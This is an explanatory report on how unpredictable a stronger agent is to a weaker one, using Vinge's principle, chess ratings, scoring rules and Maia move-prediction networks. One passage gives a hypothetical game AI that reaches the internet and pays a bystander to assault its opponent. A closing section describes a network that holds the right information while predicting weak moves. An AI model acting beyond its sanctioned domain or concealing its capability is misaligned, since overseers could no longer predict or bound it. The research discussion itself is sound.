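# How the unpredictability of a smarter agent depends on the size and domain of its advantage

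## What it means for a smarter agent to be unpredictable

A novice playing a modern chess engine cannot predict its next move but can be confident that it will win. Writers on artificial intelligence use the term Vingean uncertainty for being unsure of a smarter agent's exact actions while fairly sure that they will serve its goal. The name comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an online reference entry by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, opens with a passage in which Vinge recalls trying to write about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected the story because, he said, nobody could write it.

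The idea has since become a common premise in discussions of advanced AI, where the agent might be better than people at much more than chess. People still disagree about whether the uncertainty appears suddenly, once an agent's lead passes some size, or grows gradually with the lead. They also disagree about how far a lead in one domain makes an agent hard to predict in another. In this report, the predictor is the agent trying to guess another agent's choices, the target is that other agent, and the capability gap is how much better the target is than the predictor in a specified domain.

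### Knowing the winner and not the moves

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines that he is in a city he does not know and a friend is driving him to the airport. At each junction he has no idea whether the car will turn left, turn right or go straight on, yet he is confident that it will reach the airport. He can be confident without predicting any turn because he believes that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route, and knows the city.

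One reader of the essay replied that it is unremarkable for unpredictable actions to produce a predictable result. A thermostat set to 20°C will hold a room at 20°C, but nobody can forecast when it will switch the heating on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. Its actions vary to keep the temperature constant. This seems right as an account of the mechanism, but a chess engine is unpredictable for a different reason. Someone who knew those conditions could predict the thermostat, while a novice who can see the whole board still cannot predict the engine.

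To show what is odd about that second kind of ignorance, Yudkowsky compares two chess players. Deep Blue is the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Before each of its moves, you assign a probability to every move it could make. You can do this without any skill and still be well calibrated, meaning that the things you call 5 per cent likely happen 5 per cent of the time. If Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, for example, you can give each of them 5 per cent. The other player, RandomBlue, picks its move at random, using the probabilities you assigned to Deep Blue's moves. Your forecast for any single turn is therefore the same for both players, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and have a decent chance against RandomBlue.

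The difference between Deep Blue and RandomBlue is clearest after a surprising move. Suppose you gave a recapture a 60 per cent chance and a quiet pawn move on the far side of the board a 1 per cent chance, and your opponent makes the pawn move. If the opponent is Deep Blue, you should think your position is worse than you did a moment ago. Deep Blue plays the move it estimates is most likely to win, so it must have rated the pawn move above the recapture, and you had evidently undervalued it. If the opponent is RandomBlue, the move was a one-in-a-hundred random draw. You still have no reason to rate it highly, so you should expect to win sooner.

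You can make the same forecast for two players at every move and still see different results, because the 1 per cent you assign to a move expresses your ignorance about which move is best. Deep Blue's choice depends on which move is best, at least as far as its search can reach, whereas RandomBlue's depends only on your guess. With unlimited time to calculate, you could work out the best move yourself and would no longer face this puzzle. Yudkowsky attributes the puzzle to a lack of "logical omniscience", meaning that nobody knows everything that follows from what they know.

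Kasparov took a surprising move by Deep Blue as evidence of its strength. The program had declined to enter a position that offered it a decisive short-term advantage, and Kasparov saw in this "a very human sense of danger", as quoted in Nautilus' *Why the Chess Computer Deep Blue Played Like a Human* (2014). His inference depends on the assumption that the move came from the program's search. A fault in the program would also produce odd moves, and those should be treated like RandomBlue's.

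### How sure of the winner: Elo ratings

*Belief in Intelligence* also compares two strong human chess players. Yudkowsky, a weak player by his own account, tries to guess the moves of Kasparov and of a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". He can only guess the best move he can find, so he makes the same guess for both. His belief that Kasparov is the better player changes how much probability he puts on final positions in which Kasparov has won, but not which moves he predicts.

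Chess has a standard way of turning that belief into a number, the Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised. Each player has a rating, and the difference between two ratings gives the expected score between the players, with a win counting as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If the stronger player's rating is higher by D points, that player's expected score per game, in the usual form of the system, is

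E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

When the ratings are equal, 10^0 is 1 and the expected score is 1/2. For a gap of 200 points, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, so E = 1/1.316, or about 0.76. For a gap of 400 points, 10^(−1) is 0.1, so E = 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Over a hundred games, the stronger player should therefore score about 76 points with the 200-point gap and 91 with the 400-point gap. Every further 400 points multiplies the ratio of the two players' expected scores by ten. By this formula, an engine rated 2,000 points above a novice should lose about one point in 100,000 games, though nobody plays enough such games to check this.

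An expected score of 0.76 counts each draw as half a win, so the chance of winning may be lower than 76 per cent. Over 100 games, the score could come from 76 wins and 24 losses, or from 52 wins and 48 draws. It depends only on the difference between the ratings, so a player rated 1200 has the same expected score against one rated 1000 as a player rated 2800 has against one rated 2600. Ratings are based only on results, so they contain no information about how often the weaker player would have picked the same move as the stronger one. Two players 200 points apart might agree on most moves or on few. Experiments are needed to find out whether step-by-step predictability follows the Elo gap.

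### The copying argument

A player weaker than Deep Blue cannot predict its exact move in every position. A player who could do so would play as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted moves, and so would not be weaker. This conclusion is called Vinge's principle. Yudkowsky infers from it that Deep Blue's programmers, in making a program that played better than they did, necessarily gave up the ability to predict its moves.

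Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states two limits on the principle. It holds only in domains complicated enough to put perfect play out of reach, unlike tic-tac-toe, where a person can already play as well as anything could. It also covers only prediction "without machine aid". A reader objected on that page that one could predict every move Deep Blue makes by working through its program with pencil and paper. This is possible in principle, but given the absurd amount of time it would take, the same person could also play as well as Deep Blue by executing the program by hand. The copying argument still holds, provided that the predictor gets the same time and tools for predicting as for playing.

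The argument applies to a capability gap of any size. A player rated 10 points below an opponent can expect to score about 49 points in a hundred games, yet can no more predict that opponent perfectly than a player rated 2,000 points below can. The argument therefore rules out perfect prediction at any gap above zero, but it doesn't show how far from perfect the weaker player's predictions will be at a gap of 10 points, 400 or 2,000.

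A much weaker player can also be a good predictor. A club player might guess a grandmaster's move correctly 39 times out of 40 and still lose every game, if playing the fortieth guess would give away the queen. The copying argument limits how good the wrong guesses can be. If they were all as good as the target's actual moves, a predictor who played its own guesses would score as well as the target, which is impossible for a weaker player. In total, the wrong guesses must be worse than the target's moves by at least the gap in strength. Many slight misjudgements or a handful of disasters could make up that total, but the predictor would guess correctly far more often in the second case.

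### Rich domains and containable agents

The condition about perfect play needs to be stated more carefully, because most of what people care about predicting is not a board game. AISafety.info's *What is Vinge's principle?* calls a domain rich, relative to a given level of intelligence, if the space of possible strategies is too large or irregular for an agent at that level to find the best ones, as in chess, or if the domain's known mechanics don't let that agent set firm limits on what anyone could achieve, as in geopolitics. A practical sign of richness is that people keep discovering better strategies.

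Whether a domain is rich depends on who is predicting. Tic-tac-toe is not rich for an adult who has played a few games, but presumably is for a small child. An otherwise rich world can also have parts that are not rich. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) repeats an example from chemistry, where we know the rules well enough to be confident that no chemist, however brilliant, will turn lead into gold with non-radioactive reagents.

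An agent is containable in a domain when the predictor can hold all its possible strategies in mind, and uncontainable when it may use a strategy the predictor never considered. Agents are usually uncontainable because they have superior ability, but Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives another reason. A program may search a part of a rich domain that people find hard to search, and so surprise them even though it is less competent than they are overall. According to the entry, most anecdotes about algorithms doing unexpected things are of this kind. A surprise is therefore weak evidence of a capability gap unless the surprising choice also turned out well. The entry uses a stronger term for agents whose strategies rest on facts the predictor lacks, so that the predictor could not recognise the strategies as successful even if it saw them in advance.

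An agent can be containable in one domain and uncontainable in another. An ordinary chess engine is uncontainable for a novice on the board. Off the board, the novice can list everything the engine will do, which is print a legal move or crash. This holds however far ahead the engine is at chess, because it searches only over chess moves.

Arbital's own example is the opposite case. On the grid, a perfect tic-tac-toe player can do no better than draw against a competent human. But suppose it could modulate its transistors to act as a radio, reach the internet, and offer a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent. Its options would then extend beyond the grid, and anyone predicting its behavior from the grid alone would have the wrong domain in mind. In both examples, the answer depends on what the agent can act on and what its search covers. We can check this for a commercial chess engine,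 but for a system with general abilities and an internet connection, we have to rely much more on the assumption that it will stay within its intended domain.

### A threshold or a slope

Vinge first described the effect of superhuman intelligence as a barrier. In the 1993 essay reprinted as *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, he wrote that science-fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future", beyond which their most careful extrapolations ended in the unknowable. Applied to a single agent, this is the threshold reading of Vingean uncertainty, on which the predictor knows nothing of the target's plans past some capability gap. On the slope reading, there is no threshold, and the predictor knows less and less as the gap widens, at a rate that depends on the domain.

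The threshold and slope readings imply different curves for how often a predictor guesses the target's choice as the gap in ability between them grows. The threshold reading implies that accuracy at some point falls to the level of blind guessing, which is 5 per cent where there are 20 legal moves, and stays there. The slope reading implies that accuracy declines gradually, more steeply in some domains than in others, and stays above chance over a long range.

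In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's wall. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered them, as Hanson recounts in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. One commenter, the physicist Michael Nielsen, whom Yampolskiy quotes at length, took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable" and thought it "ridiculous" to claim that no useful predictions would remain in a world dominated by AI. He allowed that predictions might become much less reliable, but said one could at least exclude some possibilities, for instance by using the laws of physics. Hanson himself objected that a creature with human-level cognition can understand higher levels in a general way, though slowly.

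Vinge admitted that he had no decisive argument against Hanson, and he agreed that Nielsen had found clear goals that even superhuman agents could not attain. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he was ready to defend a weaker one, that progress in a superhuman world would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past progress. In *Singularity* (1998), a message to the mailing list that continued the debate, Hanson found that wording hard to object to, but noted that Vinge for some reason still liked the word "unknowable". Because "less understandable" allows for degrees, the two men were no longer far apart on that wording.

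Yudkowsky, whose writing did most to spread the term Vingean uncertainty, rejects the extreme form of the threshold reading. His entry on the subject explicitly denies that we are "epistemically helpless" before beings smarter than ourselves. The agent's goal, if we know it, is only one source of knowledge. If we can compactly describe what its past actions achieved, we may be able to guess the goal and expect more of the same. Even if we found a giant alien machine of unknown purpose, we could recognize that its superconducting cables are a good way to move electrical work from place to place, whatever the work is for. But these examples concern only ends and general means, so a person could accept them all and still hold a weaker threshold reading, in which we cannot guess the agent's specific plan.

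Yampolskiy's paper presents the unpredictability of AI as an impossibility result, but what it claims to prove is narrow, so it supports a threshold less strongly than it first appears to. The proof is the copying argument, which holds that a person who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions, and would then be as smart as something that is by definition smarter than any person. Yampolskiy concludes that it is impossible to predict "precisely and consistently" which specific actions such a system will take, even given its final goals, but he adds that this does not rule out statistical prediction that does better than chance. He also cites Rice's theorem, which states that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it has some non-trivial behaviour. That theorem covers stupid programs as well as clever ones, so it cannot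 explain why a clever one would be harder to predict.

In the same paper, Yampolskiy suggests as a rule of thumb that a predictor's surprise is proportionate to the difference in intelligence between it and the target, which fits the slope reading. He offers no data for this proportion. The rule also treats the difference in intelligence as a single quantity, but comparing the novice with the chess engine takes at least two, because the engine is far better at chess and can do nothing else.

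## Measuring how unpredictable one agent is to another

A chess engine that baffles a novice may rarely surprise a slightly weaker engine. Unpredictability therefore has to be measured for a particular predictor and target, over a particular set of situations. Changing the predictor can reverse which of two targets is harder to predict. *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011) compared the moves humans played in thousands of tournament positions with the moves preferred by the chess program Rybka 3, set to play at a rating of roughly 2700. Players rated about 1600 chose the program's preferred move 42.9 per cent of the time, and players rated about 2700 chose it 56.3 per cent of the time. Guessing Rybka's move therefore predicts the stronger players better. A separate measurement would be needed to know whether a club player also finds them easier to predict.

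The results also depend on which positions are measured. Regan and Haworth left out the first eight moves of each game, repeated positions, and positions in which one side was more than three pawns ahead. In a follow-up, *Psychometric Modeling of Decision Making Via Game Play*, Regan and Biswas add that two players' average errors are not comparable if one of them had calmer games, so they estimate both players' average errors on the same reference positions. Comparisons of the percentage of correct guesses also need to account for differences in positions.

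### Four measures on one position

Suppose the target's king is in check and its only legal moves are to capture the checking piece, step left, step right, or block the check. Two predictors assign probabilities to these moves before the target plays. The ignorant one knows only the rules and gives each move 25 per cent. The confident one reasons that players nearly always take a free piece, and gives 90 per cent to the capture, 6 to the left step, 3 to the right step and 1 to the block. The target then blocks the check.

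The ignorant predictor is calibrated but uninformative, like the forecaster who gave each of Deep Blue's 20 possible moves a 5 per cent chance. The usual principle, which *Easy Uncertainty Quantification (EasyUQ)* (2022) repeats, is to make forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated. A sharp forecast concentrates the probability on few outcomes.

Top-choice accuracy is the fraction of decisions in which the predictor's first guess matched the target's choice. The confident predictor scores 0 here, and the ignorant one, picking at random, scores a quarter on average. One position is too few to judge by. Suppose there are 100 such positions, and the confident predictor gives the same forecast each time while the target captures 55 times and plays each of the other moves 15 times. The confident predictor's accuracy is then 55 per cent, against 25 per cent for the ignorant one.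 This measure doesn't reflect how sure the predictor was, and it counts a near miss the same as a bad one.

Coverage is the share of decisions in which the target's choice is among the k options the predictor considers most likely. With a list of two, the confident predictor covers 70 per cent of the choices and the ignorant one covers 50. With a list of four, both cover everything, so a coverage figure means little without the length of the list and the number of options. Regan and Biswas tabulate something similar, which is how often a player picks the engine's first choice, its second, its third and so on. The running sum of those shares is coverage, with the engine's ranking in place of the predictor's. They point out that the second-best move may be almost as good as the best in one position and a large error in another. Outside board games, an uncontainable target may also do something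 that is on nobody's list, however long.

Log loss scores the probabilities themselves. It is the average surprise

L = −(1/n) × Σ log2 p(what the target did)

over n decisions. When the target blocks, the ignorant predictor's loss is log2 4, or 2 bits, and the confident one's is log2 100, or 6.6 bits. Perplexity is 2^L, the number of equally likely options that would give the same average surprise. Over the 100 positions the ignorant predictor stays at 2 bits and a perplexity of 4. The confident predictor comes out at 2.45 bits and a perplexity of 5.5, which is more options than there are legal moves, even though it guesses right more than twice as often. It would need to be right about 64 per cent of the time just to match someone who knows nothing. If it kept its ranking but changed its probabilities to 55, 15, 15 and 15, its loss would fall to 1.71 bits. It did know something about the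 target, and overconfidence wasted more than all of it.

Log loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they really believe. Other proper rules need not rank two imperfect forecasters in the same order. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Du, 2020) recommends always including log loss because it depends only on the probability given to what actually happened and is measured in bits. Of two forecasts that miss the true probabilities by the same margin in opposite directions, log loss favours the less confident, as *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) proves for two outcomes. A predictor that gives zero probability to what happens gets an infinite loss, so against an uncontainable target it must set aside some probability for "something I have not thought of". It then gets credit for that probability even if it had no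 idea what the something would be.

When a predictor cannot tell which of two equally good moves the target will play, it suffers one bit of log loss, even though the difference may have no consequences. The last measure is based on the consequences. It is the loss the predictor suffers given what it prepared for, minus the loss it would have suffered had it prepared for what the target actually did, averaged over decisions. In the invented position, suppose the predictor has time to work out a reply to only one move. If the target plays a different move, the predictor loses a pawn, unless that move is the block, in which case it loses a rook, worth five pawns. Both predictors know these stakes. The ignorant one prepares for the block, because any other surprise would lose it only a pawn, and it loses nothing when the target blocks. The confident one prepares for the capture and loses the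 rook.

| Over the 100 positions | Ignorant (25/25/25/25) | Confident (90/6/3/1) | Same ranking, calibrated (55/15/15/15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-choice accuracy | 25% | 55% | 55% |
| Coverage, list of two | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| Log loss | 2.00 bits | 2.45 bits | 1.71 bits |
| Perplexity | 4.0 | 5.5 | 3.3 |
| Average cost of preparing for the wrong move | 0.85 pawns | 1.05 pawns | 0.85 pawns |

The calibrated predictor in the last column knows more than the ignorant one but still prepares for the block every time, so its knowledge doesn't reduce its loss, though it would with different stakes. The loss therefore depends on the predictor's situation as well as its knowledge, and calculating it requires a value for how bad each mismatch would be. An engine can supply these values in chess, but nobody can in geopolitics, at least not beforehand.

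### From single steps to whole plans

All four measures apply to the next action. If a predictor predicts each step correctly with probability a, and the steps are independent, it predicts all n steps correctly with probability a^n. At 90 per cent per step, that probability is 35 per cent for ten steps and 12 per cent for twenty. At 50 per cent per step, it is about one in a thousand for ten steps.

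Steps usually differ in difficulty, and then the plan accuracy is the product of the separate probabilities. The physicist Marc Barthelemy works this out for chess in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025). He puts the chance that a player finds the best move at

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/Δ0))

where Δ is the gap in value between the best and second-best moves, and Δ0 is the smallest gap the player can reliably see. He sets Δ0 at 10 hundredths of a pawn for experts and 100 for beginners. Suppose the best move is half a pawn better than the next at each of eight successive turns, counting both sides. By this formula an expert finds each move 99.3 per cent of the time and the whole line 95 per cent of the time. A beginner finds each move 62 per cent of the time and the whole line about 2 per cent of the time. Where one move is far better than the rest, p is close to 1 and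 the turn hardly counts, so the length of a plan matters less than the number of real choices in it.

Barthelemy applied the formula to positions from 100 games at the 2023 World Rapid Championship, using rounded skill values to simulate beginners and experts. The formula considers only the two best moves in each position. For beginners, the uncertainty over the next eight turns stayed between 6 and 7 bits, out of a maximum of 8. For experts, it started near 4 bits, equivalent to 16 equally likely lines of play, and then fell.

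A target's successive actions often belong to one plan, so a predictor's successes on them are not independent. A predictor who understands the plan will get most of the steps right, while one who does not will get many of them wrong. Suppose a predictor has 80 per cent accuracy overall. If its successes were independent, it would predict ten steps in a row correctly 11 per cent of the time. If it instead understands the plan in half of the games, with 98 per cent accuracy in those and 62 per cent in the rest, its average accuracy is still 80 per cent, but it predicts all ten steps correctly 41 per cent of the time.

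Plan accuracy may also be lower than the formula implies. Researchers usually measure step accuracy by showing the predictor the actual position before each guess, but someone who forecasts the whole course at the start has to work out the later positions unaided and guess everyone else's replies.

Regan and Haworth's model assumes that moves are independent, though they acknowledge that real players follow plans. Regan and Biswas had to widen the error bars on their count of engine matches by a factor of about 1.15 to allow for dependence between moves and for flaws in the model, which makes 1,000 moves equivalent to about 750 independent ones. This correction is mild, but it applies to how often humans agree with an engine. A weak player's guesses at a strong player's plan could depend on one another much more strongly.

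### Where a gap in ability has to show

The copying argument, by which perfect prediction would make the predictor as strong as the target, can be made quantitative. Let the predictor play its own best guess at the target's move in every position, and let predictor and target each play the same opponent. A result called the performance difference lemma, which *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) traces to work by Howard in 1960 and by Kakade and Langford in 2002, breaks the gap between their average scores into one term per decision:

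gap = Σ [ V(target's move) − V(predictor's guess) ]

V is the score to expect if the target took over the game straight after the move. The sum runs over the decisions that come up in the predictor's own games. Wherever the guess is right the term is zero, so the whole gap has to come from the wrong guesses. With n moves per game, top-choice accuracy a and an average cost m for each wrong guess, this becomes

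gap = n × (1 − a) × m

Consider a predictor rated 400 points below its target, with an opponent as strong as the target. The target scores 0.5 per game and the predictor, by the Elo formula, 0.09. Copying cannot lift the predictor above its own strength, so the gap is at least 0.41. In a game of 40 moves, the most accurate the predictor can be is then

- 49 per cent, if a wrong guess costs 0.02 of a point on average;
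- 80 per cent, if it costs 0.05;
- 90 per cent, if it costs 0.1.

Against this opponent, the gap cannot exceed 0.5, however weak the predictor is. At a difference of 2,000 Elo points, the middle figure drops only from 80 to 75 per cent. A large difference in ability does not by itself reduce accuracy to chance.

Many chess moves are obvious, such as recapturing a queen, and a weak player guesses them as well as anyone, so the most damaging misses should fall on the other moves. If 30 of the 40 moves are obvious and 10 decide the game, a predictor can reach 80 per cent by getting all 30 obvious moves and only 2 of the decisive ones. A predictor that gets 24 of the obvious moves and 8 of the decisive ones also reaches 80 per cent, but its guesses would be far more useful.

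Averages cannot distinguish these two predictors. Cheating detection has the same problem, because a cheat may consult an engine only in hard positions. Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, prove that rearranging the same good and bad moves across positions does not change a player's average error or rate of agreement with an engine. It also does not change the test statistic of Regan's system, which the World Chess Federation uses against cheating. Accuracy figures for a stronger target are therefore more informative when researchers split them by how much was at stake in each position.

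### From the value of moves to the chance of choosing them

Regan and Haworth's model is a way to estimate how likely a player of a given strength is to choose each move. An engine first puts a value on every legal move. The model then takes the difference δ between each move's value and that of the best one, on a scale that shrinks differences when one side is already well ahead. If p0 is the probability of the best move, the probability of the i-th alternative is

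p_i = p0^(α_i), with α_i = e^((δ_i/s)^c)

and the probabilities must add up to 1, which fixes p0. The player's skill enters through s and c. The sensitivity s is small for players who notice small differences in value, and the consistency c is large for players who rarely choose poor moves. In the fit to games from 2006 to 2009, s is 0.080 and c is 0.513 for players rated 2700, and they are 0.168 and 0.436 for players rated 1600.

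These numbers can be applied to the position with four legal moves. Suppose the block is best, the capture is 0.1 worse on the model's scale, and the king's steps to the left and right are 0.5 and 1.0 worse. In a level position, those gaps are about a tenth of a pawn, two-thirds of a pawn and 1.7 pawns. The 2700 player then blocks 68 per cent of the time, captures 31 per cent of the time and makes a bad king move less than 1 per cent of the time. For the 1600 player, the figures are 60 per cent, 32 per cent and almost 9 per cent. The players choose each good move at similar rates and differ mainly in the bad moves, which the weaker player chooses about twelve times as often.

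The model fits well on average. For players rated 2700, it gives 56.2 per cent agreement with the engine's first choice, against an actual 56.3. For players rated 1600, it gives 44.0 against 42.9. Regan and Haworth fitted the model to those games, so other games are a better test. Regan and Biswas used it to infer ratings from the moves played in world championship matches from 1972 to 2012, and the inferred ratings averaged 2739 against actual ratings of 2741. For one player in one match, the estimate could be off by more than 200 points.

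The model does not help a novice predict an engine, because it needs move values from a source much stronger than the player. It therefore describes how a strong observer predicts a weaker target, whereas Vingean uncertainty concerns a weaker observer predicting a stronger one. The model also assumes that a better move is never less attractive to any player. Regan and Biswas doubt this, because weak players sometimes prefer weak moves that look good. A stronger target is most surprising when it turns down such a move.

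### Information that a limited predictor can use

For the novice's side of the problem, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, adapt the standard theory of information, which Claude Shannon founded. Shannon's theory assumes an observer with unlimited power to calculate. On that assumption an intercepted message in code tells you a great deal about the enemy's plans, because with enough computation you could decipher it. Xu and colleagues instead fix a predictive family V, the set of prediction methods that the observer is able to use. The uncertainty that remains about Y after seeing X is the lowest average log loss that any method in V achieves:

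H_V(Y|X) = min over f in V of the average of −log2 f[x](y)

The usable information is the amount by which seeing X lowers this figure:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible method, the result is Shannon's measure. If V contains only the methods a person can use without the key, the usable information in a coded message is close to zero. Deciphering the message creates usable information without adding any information in Shannon's sense.

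A chess engine that always plays the same move in the same position is like the coded message. The board determines its move, and the novice is uncertain only because their methods are limited. In the invented example, let X be the sight of the board and Y the target's move. Without the board, the four moves are just numbers in arbitrary order, and no forecast can have an expected loss below 2 bits. Suppose the novice can only look for the capture. Their best forecast is then 55%, 15%, 15% and 15%, with an expected loss of 1.71 bits, so they can use about 0.3 of the 2 bits that the board holds. The confident predictor also looked only for the capture but did worse than 1.71, because the formula is based on the best forecast in the family, however badly a particular person applies the method. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version for single cases, which can be negative. When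 the target blocks, for example, seeing the board makes the novice's forecast 0.7 bits worse.

Nobody can write down the family of methods available to a human club player, so researchers have to use stand-ins, such as a trained program of limited size. Xu and colleagues prove that a finite sample gives a reliable estimate if the family is not too complex. They also prove that enlarging the family never increases the remaining uncertainty. More time or better tools therefore never increase the uncertainty of a predictor who uses them well, but the theorem does not determine how quickly they reduce it. A codebreaker's uncertainty may stay the same for months and then drop when they find the key, which is a threshold in the predictor's resources. A chess student's uncertainty might instead fall gradually as they learn one tactical pattern after another.

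## Chess players and the moves of stronger players

A neural network trained on the games of weak chess players can be used in place of a weak player to predict a stronger player's moves, and it can do this for half a million positions. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, built a family of networks, called Maia, to imitate human players of given strengths, so that chess programs could become better teachers and partners. They also tested each network on the moves of players at every level, and so measured how well the habits of weak players predict the choices of strong ones.

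### Nine networks for nine levels

The games came from Lichess, a free website where people had by then played more than a billion games. Lichess ratings, which use a descendant of the Elo system, averaged 1525 at the time, and one player in ten was above 2000. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg sorted the games into nine rating bins, from 1100–1199 up to 1900–1999, and kept only games in which both players were in the same bin. They trained one network per bin, on 12 million games each. Each network receives the current position and each player's last six moves, and its prediction is the move it rates most likely for a human.

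The test used 10,000 other games from each bin. It excluded the first five moves by each side, because many players memorize openings, and every move made with less than 30 seconds left on the clock, when players may move almost at random. This left about 500,000 positions per bin. The score is top-choice accuracy.

Each network most accurately predicted the moves of players near its own level, usually one bin higher. The network trained on 1100-rated players peaked at 50.8 per cent, on players rated 1200, and the one trained on 1900-rated players peaked at 52.9 per cent, on players rated 1900. Accuracy fell smoothly on both sides of the peak. The lowest accuracy of any network was 46 per cent, for the 1900 network predicting 1100-rated players, so the 1100 network must have predicted 1900-rated players at least as well. Across 800 rating points, predicting stronger players was no harder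 than predicting weaker ones, so some of the loss of accuracy comes from differences between players, regardless of which is stronger.

### How accuracy falls as the target gets stronger

*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) later tested the same networks on a wider range of players, along with a new network that takes the players' ratings as an input. It grouped players by their Lichess rating in Rapid, a format of medium-length games: Skilled (up to 1600), Advanced (1600 to 2000) and Master (above 2000). The Master group includes a tenth of the site's players, so it is broader than its name suggests.

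| Moves guessed correctly (%) | Skilled (up to 1600) | Advanced (1600–2000) | Master (over 2000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia trained on 1100-rated players | 51.5 | 49.1 | 45.9 |
| Maia trained on 1500-rated players | 50.8 | 52.6 | 50.8 |
| Maia trained on 1900-rated players | 48.5 | 52.3 | 53.2 |
| Maia-2 | 51.7 | 54.2 | 53.9 |
| Stockfish, searching to depth 15 | 36.9 | 39.8 | 44.6 |
| Leela, strongest version tested | 40.0 | 44.3 | 47.8 |

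The first row is the closest thing here to a weak player guessing stronger players' moves. Accuracy drops by 2.4 points from the first group to the second and by 3.3 points from the second to the third. Every player in the top group is rated at least 400 points above every player in the bottom group, so accuracy falls on average by at most 1.4 points per hundred rating points.

That is a gentle slope for a huge gap in playing strength. The Master players are rated at least 800 points above those whose games trained the first network. If Lichess ratings behave like Elo ratings, the weaker player would score about one point in a hundred games against the stronger. The network still picks the stronger player's move 46 per cent of the time. Random guessing would manage about 5 per cent or less, since *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) uses 20 as a conservative estimate of the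 average number of legal moves. If accuracy kept falling by 1.4 percentage points per 100 rating points, it would not reach 5 per cent until the target player was another 2,900 points stronger. The trend may not stay linear that far, and no human player is rated so high, but there is no sign of a threshold within the range of human ratings.

One reason for the gentle slope is that players of very different strength mostly want to make the same move. Tang and colleagues took fixed positions and changed only the rating that Maia-2 received for the player to move. The predicted move changed in at most 22 per cent of positions. In the other 78 per cent or more, as far as Maia-2 can tell, the most popular move is the same at both ends of the scale. (The separately trained 1100 and 1900 networks agree less often, in 65 per cent of positions, but some of that disagreement is noise from training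 them apart.)

The third column of the table compares different predictors on the same target, Master players. The 1100 network misses 54.1 per cent of their moves, and a network trained on 1900-rated players misses 46.8 per cent. Raising the predictor's rating by 800 points therefore removes only about a seventh of the misses. The rest would remain even for a predictor close to the Masters' own level, so a gap in ability cannot explain them.

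Log loss also worsens gradually as players get stronger. On another set of positions, Tang and colleagues found that the 1100 network's perplexity rose from 5.05 for Skilled players to 5.56 for Advanced and 6.01 for Master players, a total increase of a quarter of a bit per move. The 1900 network's rose from 4.44 to 4.86. Oddly, the 1900 network had a lower perplexity than the 1100 network even for Skilled players, though its first guesses for that group were right less often. This may be because the two measures come from different positions, or because the 1100 network is overconfident when it is wrong. Either way, the mismatch is a reason not to rely on any single figure from these tables.

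### From one move to ten

By the compounding formula, the 1100 network's chance of guessing ten moves in a row is

- 0.13 per cent against Skilled players (0.515^10);
- 0.08 per cent against Advanced players (0.491^10);
- 0.04 per cent against Master players (0.459^10).

A drop of 5.6 percentage points in the chance of guessing a single move becomes a threefold drop in the chance of guessing ten in a row. The 1900 network guesses ten Master moves in a row 0.18 per cent of the time, more than four times as often as the 1100 network.

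These figures could be off in either direction. If successes cluster, a run of ten is more common than the formula gives. But the networks were given the actual position before each guess. A person who had to write down the next ten moves at the start would also have to guess the opponent's ten replies. If those were equally hard to guess, the chance of guessing all twenty would be about one in six million for the 1100 network and one in 300,000 for the 1900 network.

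Both numbers are small, which matters more here than the ratio between the two networks. Nobody can predict the next ten moves of a player of their own strength, so failing to predict a stronger player's moves is poor evidence that the stronger player's plan is beyond our understanding. To detect the effect of the gap in strength, we need to compare our predictions with what the stronger player's peers could have predicted.

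The 46 per cent figure must also fit the copying argument, which requires the wrong guesses to account for the whole gap in strength. Suppose a player rated 1100 guessed with the network's accuracy. Against an opponent as strong as the target, the target would score 0.5 per game and the weak player about 0.01, so copying must lose at least 0.49 of a point. A 40-move game would contain about 22 wrong guesses, so each would need to lose at least 0.023 of a point on average. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg label a move a blunder when it lowers the player's chance of winning by 10 percentage points or more, which is over four times that average loss. A player can therefore lose nearly every game to someone whose moves they guess almost half the time, even if none of their wrong guesses is a blunder.

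### How far the network can stand in for a person

A Maia network predicts the move that players of a given rating usually play, which can differ from the move that any one of them would play. Taking the most common choice among many weak players filters out individual players' oversights. That may be why each network best predicts the moves of players slightly stronger than those it learned from. A single 1100-rated player would probably match fewer of a strong player's moves than the 1100 network does, because some of that player's guesses would rest on mistakes that other 1100-rated players don't share.

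People may, however, predict stronger players better than the networks do. The networks learned from games in which players had a few minutes for all their moves, and they answer without looking ahead. A person can take longer, and can reason that a strong player would not leave a knight hanging even if the person often does. How much this helps is unclear. A weak player trying to predict a strong one can still hardly do better than name the best move they can find, as Yudkowsky argued about guessing Kasparov's moves.

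A further problem is that a network may imitate weak play without having a weak player's limits. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, tested this on Maia-2. They collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder at a low rating setting and the best move at a high one. They trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the network's internal state. The classifiers were about 96 per cent accurate, and the rating setting made almost no difference. At a low setting, the network still held the information about the threat but predicted a move that did not take it into account.

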